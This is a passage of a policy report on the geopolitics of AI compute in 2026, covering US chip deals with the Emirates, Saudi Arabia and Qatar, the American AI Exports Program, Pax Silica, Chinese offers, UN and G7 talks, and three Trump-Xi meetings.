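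Saudi Arabia has a weaker version of the deal. Humain still needs licences. On the day it received permission for 35,000 chips, it said it planned to buy 600,000, so the permission covered about 6% of the plan. In October 2026 it agreed to deploy 27,000 GPUs with Nvidia, which would fit within that allowance if enough of it is left. In May 2025 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman promised $600 billion of investment in the United States, and that November he raised the figure to almost $1 trillion.

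In a deal with Qatar on 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). At 2.2 kilowatts each, 300,000 chips would need 660 megawatts. A week later, Nvidia announced that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030 (Morningstar, *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips*, 2026). The Israeli figure is a company's sales plan, whereas the Qatari figure is a government limit.

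| | Emirates | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 500,000 a year, on 2025 press reports | 35,000 authorised for Humain in November 2025 | Up to 300,000 through 2028 |
| Share for the national company | About a fifth, for G42 | All 35,000 | A third, for QAI |
| Investment promised | $1.4 trillion over ten years | Almost $1 trillion | Part of a $1.2 trillion partnership |
| How chips get in | Licence exception for approved entities | Licences | Authorisations under the deal |

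The investment figures deserve scepticism. Qatar's $1.2 trillion is more than five times its annual economic output, and it includes many kinds of business besides investment. The Emirati promise to match data centres is easier to check by comparing the megawatts in the two countries.

#### Security terms and customers

The Commerce Department says the Qatari deal has strict requirements on physical access, remote access and "Know Your Customer" checks, in which an operator establishes who its customers are and who owns them. BIS will monitor compliance. The department also says earlier deals in the region had similar terms, and it made the 2025 authorisations for G42 and Humain conditional on security and reporting duties. But the published announcements leave out how often BIS may inspect, what the companies must report and what happens if they break the rules, so outsiders cannot tell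 whether G42 or Humain is meeting its conditions.

American companies get most of the chips in both the Emirati and the Qatari deals. When the American and Emirati governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus, they reserved its compute for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The United States therefore has a claim over most of the machines because their operators are American, as well as because the chips are. The host country controls a smaller national stock of chips.

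The remaining worry is that G42 might serve Chinese companies. That possibility had made licences for G42 contentious, but a former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the July rule ends that debate inside the administration. The November rule on remote access restores some control, since it covers large-scale service to Chinese customers from data centres anywhere.

Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the July rule on other grounds, saying that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The same royal is behind MGX, an investment company whose chip applications BIS now plans to "favorably review". If private payments affected the terms, the published list of what each side gave would be incomplete. Warren's statement shows a conflict of interest, but not that the purchase changed the rule.

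Congress could still disrupt the deals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November and returned within weeks. Supporters of several chip-control bills used the turmoil to push to add them to the annual defence bill. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the Gulf contracts rest on agreements between governments and would survive a change at Nvidia.

### Selling the whole stack

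For most countries, which cannot offer a trillion dollars, the United States has a sales programme. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) announced the American AI Exports Program, which promotes "full-stack" packages, meaning everything from chips to finished applications. The administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, and has renamed the programme accordingly. Its office is the Commerce Department's National SI Center, which the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes as the main gateway for exporting American SI technology.

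The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out how it works. Companies form a consortium led by an American "anchor member" and offer products in five layers:

1. chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services;
2. data pipelines and labelling;
3. AI models;
4. cybersecurity;
5. applications, for example in healthcare or farming.

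No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from or be controlled by a "country of concern", such as China. At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally come from US manufacturing. That could be difficult for a package of standard Nvidia servers, because most of the chips and memory come from Taiwan and South Korea. But the 51% figure is a presumption, and the department can approve a package that misses it.

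A foreign company can provide the largest part of the hardware layer, or the models, only in a package for its own country and only if the Secretary of Commerce finds that this serves the American national interest. The programme calls such a company a "National Champion Enterprise". A government that wants its own cloud company in charge therefore needs American officials' approval.

Selected consortia get help from American diplomats, priority in licence reviews and referrals to government lenders, but no guarantee of a licence, a loan or a customer. By the end of June 2026 companies had submitted 78 applications. In November the department selected 33 consortia with 19 different anchor companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). A second route opened on 30 November for groups pursuing a particular foreign deal. These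 groups need to supply only the layers the buyer wants. IFP had asked for this kind of flexibility because many developing countries have no use for a package the size of a data centre. It cites Microsoft and G42's gigawatt project in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled, as a warning against building ahead of demand.

The programme has little money of its own. IFP calculates that the two agencies likely to finance it have about $305 billion to commit over six years, or roughly $51 billion a year, across all their projects. The big American cloud companies were expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026. Government finance could make a difference in a small market that private lenders consider risky, but it will not change Microsoft's plans for Europe.

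Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. Announcements cannot show whether this has happened. IFP proposes better measures, including how soon data centres start running, how heavily customers use them and whether cloud customers renew their contracts. These would show whether a project succeeded, but not whether it would have done so without the programme. Finding that out would require comparing selected consortia with similar ones that the department turned down.

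#### The November offers

The White House published the programme's first offers to South-East Asia on 18 November in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Economic Deals for American Workers* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *‘Whoever wins SI wins’* that several of the technology deals are intentions or negotiations rather than signed contracts.

| Country | Offer | Status |
|---|---|---|
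| Philippines | American SI technology for a sovereign cloud | Agreement to cooperate |
| Philippines | AI support for the defence department, $37 million | Contract announced |
| Philippines | Modernised defence cloud, $63 million | Commitment by the department |
| Malaysia | Sovereign SI cloud for the government, from an unnamed American consortium | Announced by the two leaders |
| Brunei | Rimba data centre with American suppliers, nearly $1 billion | Intention to award the tender |

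The White House valued all the trip's commercial deals at more than $17 billion, but $12 billion of that is for Boeing aircraft. The two Philippine defence projects come to $100 million, or less than 1% of the total.

Malaysia received its offer two days after the Commerce Department announced that chip shipments there would need a licence. The licence requirement exempts companies with American parents, so an American consortium can still bring in chips for the government's cloud. Malaysia can describe the cloud as sovereign, but an American supplier builds it and American law governs the chips.

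### The threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November, two days after those offers, President Trump told reporters that American companies building data centres abroad would face a "tremendous tax". He added that he had not yet told his officials, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*. Trump presented the tax as a way to stay ahead of China and keep jobs at home, and said he would stop a project in Finland. He gave no rate, starting date or list of companies. He also cited no legal authority, according to Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026).

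No order or law enacting the penalty had been reported by early December. A tax would need an act of Congress. BIS could do something similar without Congress by restricting chip shipments to American-run sites abroad, but it has so far made such shipments easier. The November rule exempts American companies from licence requirements in five countries. Three days after Trump's remarks, the Commerce Department set aside up to 200,000 chips for American-run data centres in Qatar.

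A real penalty would work against the rest of American policy. Richardson and colleagues estimate that American companies operate about half of the investment in data centres abroad. This gives the United States a legal claim over those sites. If a tax drove the companies out, local or Chinese operators would take over some of the business. Some of the work would also be hard to bring home. Reuters' *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026) notes that developers place data centres near users to reduce delays in tasks such as processing payments.

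The threat of a large tax harms a host country even if the tax is never imposed. A government negotiating with Microsoft or Oracle now has to consider that the company might face one halfway through construction, and lenders will consider it too.

### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a partnership on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its declaration with the United States that month. Qatar, the Emirates and India had signed by the end of February 2026.

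The declaration is a statement of intent with no legal force. It lists compute and semiconductors among the fields in which members should cooperate, and calls on them to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. It gives nobody a right to buy chips, sets no quotas and contains no common rule on which customers a data centre may serve. Among the members, Japan and South Korea make equipment and memory, Australia has minerals, and the Gulf states have capital and energy.

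Singapore's experience is the best test of what membership in Pax Silica is worth. It was among the first to sign, and less than a year later BIS listed it among five countries with a higher risk of diversion. Membership did not protect it from a licence requirement that countries such as Australia and Japan do not face. Two weeks after the new rule, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, tried to reassure the region by saying that "trustworthy entities will continue to get access to American technology", according to Garekar (2026), in *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. His promise was to entities, so a country's signature will not be enough and the United States will judge each company individually.

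Helberg also said that he wanted Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres. He pointed out that knowing a chip's location is not enough, because someone on the other side of the world may be using it. A common standard could become Pax Silica's first real rule on compute, but only if other members recognised it and BIS granted faster licences to operators that met it. Helberg announced neither step.

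The United States and the Philippines plan a Pax Silica industrial hub in the Philippines, and Helberg has had to answer suggestions that it could weaken Manila's jurisdiction there (Seth 2026, *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub*). A host that gives up some authority over a site, as with a data embassy, may later want it back.

### A coalition of democracies

Pax Silica admits countries that are useful to the supply chain, including two Gulf monarchies. The Carnegie proposal by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy would instead unite democracies, which would pool their land, power generation, capital markets and supply-chain strengths. The old Diffusion Rule had a similar inner circle of 18 allies, but the United States wrote and withdrew it unilaterally.

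Phillips-Robins and colleagues give two main reasons for choosing members by their form of government. One is that the countries hosting AI infrastructure will influence who controls the technology and what values it has. The other is that authoritarian governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures, so a race they lead would carry a higher risk of catastrophic accidents. The second reason is stronger for sites that develop new models than for sites that run finished ones, since a data centre in Abu Dhabi that runs an OpenAI model gives its host little say over how OpenAI tests that model.

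They also argue that no democracy can build enough on its own, including the United States, where limited grid capacity, permits and public opposition hinder construction. The allies are far behind. All of Europe's publicly reported large AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major AI cluster publicly known to be running.

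The proposal's choice of members looks costly under its own financial model. A project takes about 20 months longer in Germany than in the Emirates, so a coalition that kept AI developers out of the Gulf would delay them. If each year's delay to a 100-megawatt site costs $543 million, moving a gigawatt of planned capacity to a country that is 20 months slower could cost roughly $9 billion. Faster permits in Europe or another war in the Gulf would reduce that cost.

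The United States would also give something up in such a coalition. It already has about 72% of the world's AI compute and can make bilateral deals whenever it likes. Its allies have something to trade, since the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply machines, materials, memory and chips that American companies cannot do without. In return, they would presumably want a guarantee that Washington would not cut them off, as happened to the users who lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. Without that guarantee, the coalition would be hard to distinguish from Pax Silica, but giving it would limit a freedom of action that successive American administrations have used often.

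### What China offers

China offers other countries chips, cloud services, data centres and models, and has had the least success with chips. Huawei produces less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, and Chinese companies are themselves short of compute. If Huawei exported a tenth of its output, those exports would equal less than 0.4% of Nvidia's output.

The few attempts to sell Huawei's chips abroad have gone badly. In mid-2025 Huawei was reportedly offering small numbers of older Ascend chips to buyers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, with no confirmed sale. That May, a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips. Her office withdrew the remarks within a day, and the trade ministry said the project was private. A week before the announcement, BIS had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export law. Malaysia's retreat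 may therefore have had more to do with American pressure than with the quality of the chips.

Chinese cloud providers have found more customers. Huawei opened a cloud region in Saudi Arabia in 2023, and Alibaba opened its third data centre in Malaysia and its second in Dubai in 2025. The World Bank estimates that China's share of cloud exports had reached 6% by 2021. Yet Chinese operators outside China accounted for 6% of the 775 projects that Richardson and colleagues found, and only 1% of the investment. They run many small sites, hardly any of which are for AI.

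China can offer poorer governments a loan, equipment and a building contractor in one package. Senegal opened a national data centre near Dakar in 2021 with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment, and moved government data there from servers abroad. The centre cost around $80 million, which would buy fewer than 2,000 Nvidia chips at the Norwegian price. Such a site can store tax records and run public services, which may be all the government needs. The host takes on debt and depends on Huawei for maintenance, but it does not have to remove American equipment or report its customers to Beijing. An American consortium, by contrast, cannot include even a Chinese subcontractor.

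IFP thinks China could win smaller markets by bundling a modest number of AI chips with telecoms equipment and other infrastructure. That is plausible, because a ministry that wants to run one chatbot doesn't need a gigawatt of computing capacity. Such deals would also affect the balance of computing power less than the number of countries might suggest.

China's most successful AI export is its open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which buyers can run on Nvidia hardware without any Chinese chips. Singapore is close to the United States on security, but in 2025 its national programme, AI Singapore, built a version of its language model for South-East Asia on Qwen. IFP warns that selling hardware alone lets buyers run Chinese software on it. The requirement for five layers is meant to prevent this, but a buyer who controls the machines can add a Chinese model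 later.

### Does supplying compute buy influence?

American support for exporting compute rests largely on the idea that customers will stay close to their supplier. The argument has four steps:

1. A country that builds its services on one supplier's compute will find it expensive to switch.
2. The supplier can therefore hurt the country by cutting it off.
3. The country knows this, and so takes the supplier's wishes into account.
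4. This goes on for as long as the country needs compute.

The first two steps are most convincing for cloud services. IFP calls these services "sticky" because customers keep paying for storage, software and support as well as chips, and a competitor would have to replace them all. An American operator can also revoke a customer's access, whereas chips that a country owns keep working for several years. Models are the easiest part to replace because many applications can switch between them with modest changes.

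The third step depends on the country's expectations. Suppose the supplier demands something of Veldia, the invented host from earlier. Veldia gains from complying if

(q − p) × L > d

where L is what Veldia would lose if the supplier cut it off, q is the chance of a cut-off if it refuses, p is the chance of one even if it complies, and d is the cost of doing what the supplier wants.

Suppose a cut-off would cost Veldia $1 billion, and the chance of one is 60% if Veldia refuses the supplier's demands and 5% if it complies. Veldia will then accept demands that cost it up to $550 million. If it arranges a backup that halves its loss from a cut-off, that limit falls to $275 million. If instead the supplier becomes so unpredictable that even customers that comply face a 40% chance of a cut-off, the limit falls to $200 million. With both changes, the limit falls to $100 million.

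#### Buyers who want a way out

Many buyers are already trying to reduce L. According to IFP, most countries want American technology without depending on it, and large "swing states" such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have good reason to deal with both Washington and Beijing. A cautious government will try to negotiate away the features that make a cloud service hard to leave, and talk of American "dominance" encourages it to do so. IFP recommends data centres inside the buyer's country and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted from the operator while the chip works on it. These measures would make the offer more attractive, but the operator could still turn the machines off, so the United States would keep most of its leverage and the buyer would remain almost as worried.

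As a backup, Chinese clouds and a few open-weight models running on a country's own chips could keep essential services going through a dispute, even if they could not be used to train a frontier model. China is no safer as a sole supplier, however. It imposed export licences on several rare earths in 2025 during its trade dispute with the United States, so a careful buyer would want suppliers from both countries.

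#### Suppliers who change their minds

American policy has meanwhile raised the risk that host countries will lose access to American compute. Washington dropped the Diffusion Rule after four months, reversed itself on the H20 and cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models, including those in allied countries, for weeks. In one week of November 2026, Malaysia was offered a sovereign cloud, subjected to a new licence requirement and threatened with a tax on American companies that build there. Some of these changes had good reasons, but they still suggest to a government deciding whether to rely on American compute for 15 years that good behaviour does not guarantee supply.

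#### Evidence from the Emirates

The clearest case of influence is G42. To get closer to American suppliers, it phased out Huawei equipment and sold its holdings in Chinese companies by early 2024, before most of the chips arrived. Malaysia's instruction to its data centres not to serve Megaspeed is a smaller example. In both cases the prospect of future chips was enough to bring about the change, and the demand was about technology, where the supplier could easily check compliance.

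Evidence that compute changes a country's wider foreign policy is weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presents the July rule as a reward for Emirati help against Iran, and BIS cited the Emirates' role in the war as a reason for the rule, according to Baker McKenzie. But Iranian drones had hit data centres in the Emirates, so the country had its own reasons to help. BIS also cited commercial ties and the Emirates' commitment to export controls, and nothing public shows which of its reasons mattered most.

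The July rule may reduce American influence. When G42 needed a licence for each large purchase, Washington could ask for something in return each time. Now, to apply pressure, it would have to take away an existing benefit from a country with over $1 trillion invested in the United States. The American companies on the same list would probably object to any dispute that put their own data centres at risk.

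## What states are negotiating about AI and compute

A bilateral deal can bring chips to Abu Dhabi or Doha, but it does not bind China or give anything to the countries left out. Only wider talks could produce rules that do either. In 2026, governments discussed AI in New Delhi in February, at the G7 summit in France in June, and at the United Nations in Geneva and a Chinese conference in Shanghai in July. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also met three times that year. None of these talks produced a limit on compute or gave any country a right to it.

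### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from every region, writes an annual report on the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, scientists and campaigners to discuss it. The Dialogue meets for two days a year, and the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as a "non-negotiating format", in which participants compare practices instead of drafting treaties. The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, therefore could not have produced a binding limit on compute.

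The UN has a clearer mandate to discuss access. The Global Digital Compact, which its members adopted in 2024, lists "open training data and compute" among the resources that international partnerships should make more widely available, but it doesn't specify how much should be provided or by whom.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's first report attributes about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers to the United States and 15% to China, leaving 10% for all other countries combined. Researchers working with Epoch AI published the same percentages for March 2025, using a dataset that covers at most about a fifth of the world's AI compute. If the panel used those figures, they were more than a year old when it presented them. The UN cannot make operators report their chips,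 so like everyone else it depends on private researchers for its figures.

The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, refused to recommend policies because they thought it would politicise the evidence. That leaves governments to choose the priorities. In the consultations before Geneva, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building includes training and data as well as compute, but the governments' ranking makes sense because most member states have hardly any AI chips, and so have little reason to start with restraints.

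In Geneva, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for guaranteed access for developing countries. He also wanted all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. If enforced, this would restrict how compute is powered. The Abu Dhabi campus, for instance, would have to give up its gas and nuclear power. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The European Union warned against a race to the bottom.

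Tanner and colleagues also summarise a closed discussion held two weeks later. Some participants saw Geneva as the first real chance for developing countries to shape the rules, while others found it abstract. The Dialogue may have little time to become more concrete, because its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, although the panel has a three-year term.

### New Delhi and Évian

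India made access the theme of its AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The United States and China both endorsed the summit's declaration, which refers to a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI meant to widen access to basic AI resources. The charter is voluntary and non-binding, which helps explain why both could accept it. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

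The G7 is small enough to do more, and it includes the United States and Japan, two important suppliers to the chip industry. When its leaders met at Évian from 15 to 17 June, France invited the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies to a working lunch on regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. The leaders adopted nine declarations. The AI commitments that Tanner and colleagues describe concern children, such as adapting a chatbot's language to a child's age and acting together against AI-generated abuse material. AI infrastructure, supply chains and sharing information about incidents came up in discussion.

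The G7 summit opened three days after an American order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models, including users in the other six member countries. It was an obvious time for the G7 to agree to guarantee supply among allies.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China wants its own international AI institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at Shanghai's annual AI conference in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. At the next Shanghai conference, in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

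China's texts deal with computing power more directly than most. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the government published at the 2025 conference, calls for faster construction of data centres and computing infrastructure, help for developing countries to use AI, and a unified system of standards for computing power. In 2026 China's planning agency added an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including "intelligent computing", the usual Chinese term for AI compute.

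The request for common standards is the closest any of these governments has come to proposing a shared way to count compute. The main unit governments use now is total processing performance, which comes from American export law and which the United States uses to decide which chips China may not have. With a shared unit, governments could compare an Ascend chip with an Nvidia one without adopting the American rules. But standards can favour whoever writes them. If the new organisation adopted a measure that suited Huawei's chips, negotiators of any later agreement would first have to reconcile that measure with total processing performance.

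The best reason for a country in Africa or Central Asia to join is that China offers a seat in an organisation that intends to share technology, whereas the American offer is a commercial package with conditions on who else may take part. But China is short of advanced chips itself, so for the next few years the organisation can probably offer more in models, training courses and standards than in computing power.

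Membership of rival American and Chinese groups may matter less than either sponsor hopes. The American-led Pax Silica had 24 signatories after its June summit, but its declaration does not require them to stay out of a Chinese organisation.

### What countries with little compute are asking for

The demand for shared access is based on figures like those in a 2025 report by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology. The report, which Camelli and de Mooij cite, found that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. India has at least five AI computing hubs and Japan at least four, while more than 150 countries have none.

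Governments and advisers have proposed to close the gap with subsidies, with pooled hardware or with both.

| Proposal | Who would pay | What users would get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund on AI | Voluntary donors, with a target of $3 billion | Skills, data and affordable compute | Guterres asked for it in New Delhi in February 2026 |
| Infrastructure access framework | A voluntary fund or credits | Regional hubs, shared compute, datasets in more languages | Proposal by Camelli and de Mooij |
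| Africa AI Fund | Governments, companies and donors, with a target of $60 billion | Infrastructure, training and finance for African companies | African governments endorsed the plan in April 2025 |
| Eurasian pooling | Member states | Shared data centres and models | Kyrgyzstan proposed it in May 2026 |

The sums are targets, so they measure the demand better than they measure what anyone has promised to pay. They also look different next to the cost of chips. Suppose a fund gave each of 150 countries the use of 1,000 H100s. At the price Tencent reportedly pays Oracle, about $14,000 per chip per year, the cost would be

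150 × 1,000 × $14,000 = $2.1 billion a year

Guterres's $3 billion would run out after about 17 months, even if none of it went to skills or data. The 150,000 chips would still be a small amount of compute by industry standards, equal to only 13% of the compute at one American site, Colossus 2 in Memphis.

If a country had no H100s, its government could use a thousand of them to run open-weight models and offer services in local languages, though a thousand is far too few to train a frontier model.

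Compute credits are quick to hand out and need no local power station, but the money goes to an existing cloud company, which can end the service. A regional hub takes years to build but is harder to switch off from abroad. Camelli and de Mooij's framework includes both and leaves the choice to negotiation.

The AI for Good Global Commission met for the first time on 8 July. Its members include the leaders of Iceland, Kazakhstan and Singapore, which all host data centres or want to, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They could donate chip-hours and provide the sites to run them, but the commission has so far concentrated on its stated priority, the 2.2 billion people who are not yet online and who need a phone signal before they need GPUs.

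#### Pooling among neighbours

At a forum of the Eurasian Economic Union on 28 May, Kyrgyzstan's president, Sadyr Japarov, asked the members to develop joint AI models and create "shared computing capacities and data centers", the news agency Trend reported. The union consists of Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan. Japarov argued that by pooling their efforts, the five countries could become "full-fledged architects of the global digital agenda" as well as users.

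Building data centres with partners is economically reasonable for Kyrgyzstan, which produces compute cheaply in Lokshin's model but has too few customers of its own to justify many data centres. Partners could supply the capital and the demand. Pooling already works in the European Union, where member states and the EU budget share the cost of supercomputers through a joint body called EuroHPC, and the funders receive machine time largely in proportion to what they paid.

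Chips are the main obstacle to a shared data centre. Russia and Belarus are under American arms embargoes, so the November rule on remote access applies to their companies. If the data centre used Nvidia hardware, its operator would need an American licence to provide Russian and Belarusian customers with a combined total of more than 757 H100s' worth of computing power. Russia is the union's largest economy and would presumably want more than that. Armenia and Kazakhstan have the most to lose, because their own projects depend on American licences, and Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica a month after Japarov's speech. The members could buy Chinese chips instead, if Huawei had any available. They could also build separate data centres and share only the models and data, which would be easier to arrange but would leave Kyrgyzstan short of compute.

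### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

The United States and China together have over 80% of the world's AI compute, so an agreement between them could do more than any of the larger forums. Their leaders discussed AI repeatedly in 2026, but the published results covered compute only indirectly.

#### Beijing, May

At the first meeting, in mid-May, Trump was full of praise for Xi, whose language was much more restrained, according to WBUR's *China's take on the Trump summit* (2026). The two governments chartered a Board of Investment and a Board of Trade. The Board of Trade, set up to negotiate about goods, covers only "nonsensitive" ones, which excludes advanced AI chips.

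#### Washington, September

Chinese and US officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi arrived for a state visit shortly afterwards.

Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position. Xi, however, said that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), which describes the exchange as the first time the leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

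Both governments then announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) says the dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". The White House used almost the same sentence, but with "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to adopt the new term. China's list does not mention such an agreement and uses "AI" throughout. None of its eight points concerns chips, data centres or export controls.

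The summit brought no major breakthrough, but analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later described the channel as a direct way for each country to alert the other to serious incidents. For example, if an AI system attacked a Chinese power grid from American servers, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack.

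A channel between two governments is poorly suited to the compute trade, which can involve several countries. Suppose a Chinese company's model went out of control on chips that a British operator runs in Indonesia. Stopping it could require help from Britain and Indonesia, which are not part of the arrangement. The announced terms also don't define an incident, so each government can decide for itself when to report one.

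#### Shenzhen, November

In a speech on 10 November, before the third meeting of the dialogue, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Testing methods are a convenient subject for rivals because a government can share some of them without giving up any chips.

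Six days later, the Commerce Department announced the remote access rule. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met on the sidelines of the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The day before the meeting, Xi had called on the region's economies to coordinate more closely on AI, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026).

After the hour-long meeting, Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted at least "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that, by Trump's account, they did not discuss what the minimum would be. Trump also said that day that he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it. The phrase therefore reflects a shared interest that is weak on the American side.

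*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the official Chinese account of the meeting from the news agency Xinhua. In that account, Xi asked for more communication and coordination on the security risks of AI, and Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account does not mention guardrails.

A day later Bessent announced something more definite, telling the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) reports that he called this one of the main achievements of the trip. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that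 neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding builds on a narrower statement from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue, September | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next session, September | By November | In November |
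| Incident channel, September | Agreed | Agreed |
| Rare earths, September | Work continues on American concerns about shortages | Not among the eight points |
| Guardrails, November | Both leaders want a minimum, undefined | Not in Xinhua's account, which has Xi calling for human control of AI |
| Military AI, November | People must take part in decisions | Not in Xinhua's account |

The incident channel is the most solid result because both governments announced it in nearly the same words. The promise on military AI is known mainly from Bessent's description, although it is close to what Xi had been saying publicly since September.

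Bessent described American policy on compute as settled. The H200 remains the best Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence, and he said the new rule had curtailed remote access. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that chip controls remained in dispute after the meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They will have less time for AI because they still have to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

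### Why compute stays off the table

Talks about testing or incidents let the United States and China both gain something at once. Because the United States starts with 72% of the world's AI compute and China with about 10%, talks about quantities of compute don't offer this, at least at first.

| Possible limit | Effect on the United States | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep what they have now | Keeps a lead of about 7 to 1 | Stays behind for as long as the limit lasts |
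| Both go down to China's present level | Turns off 86% of its compute | Turns off nothing |
| Both may reach America's present level | Stops building at once | Can grow about sevenfold |

If China's compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the recent growth rate of the world's 8-bit capacity, it would take about two years to reach the American level in the last row. Each of these limits would require one country to give up almost everything that the other gains. A compromise between the limits is possible in principle, but negotiators would have to explain at home why their country had accepted any of the loss.

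#### The American case for keeping the lead

The United States would give up an advantage it certainly has in return for a promise it could not fully verify. Bessent called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. A developer that is well ahead can also spend months testing a model before release, whereas one that is level with its rivals may feel it has to hurry.

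A treaty would also limit the US government's freedom to set export controls, which it now does alone, and would have to restrict American companies as well as Chinese ones.

The case is weakest on accidents. Having seven times as much compute as China does not protect Americans from a dangerous system built by an American company, and competition may make such a system more likely. The lead may also lose value over time. A country that expects a rival to catch up does best to bargain while it is still far ahead. Bessent thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind, which would mean there is no hurry to bargain.

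#### The Chinese case against controls

China sees American controls as an attempt to hold back its development, and thinks a limit on compute agreed while they remain in force would make its disadvantage permanent. After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said relations should rest on fairness, which he defined as including "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Wang was speaking about relations in general, but the phrase describes China's complaint about chips well.

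The American rules give this complaint some force. The United States justifies its controls as a way to keep AI from strengthening China's army, but the remote access rule covers customers based on where they are headquartered. An operator would need a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company for reading medical scans, just as it would to rent them to a supplier to the army. The administration has also tightened and loosened the controls during trade disputes, which makes it harder to believe that security is the only reason for them.

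American officials can answer that a Chinese company could not refuse its government's request to hand over a model, so the company's current business is a poor guide to the risk. They can also point out that China also seeks advantages by restricting exports of rare earths, which the American chip industry needs.

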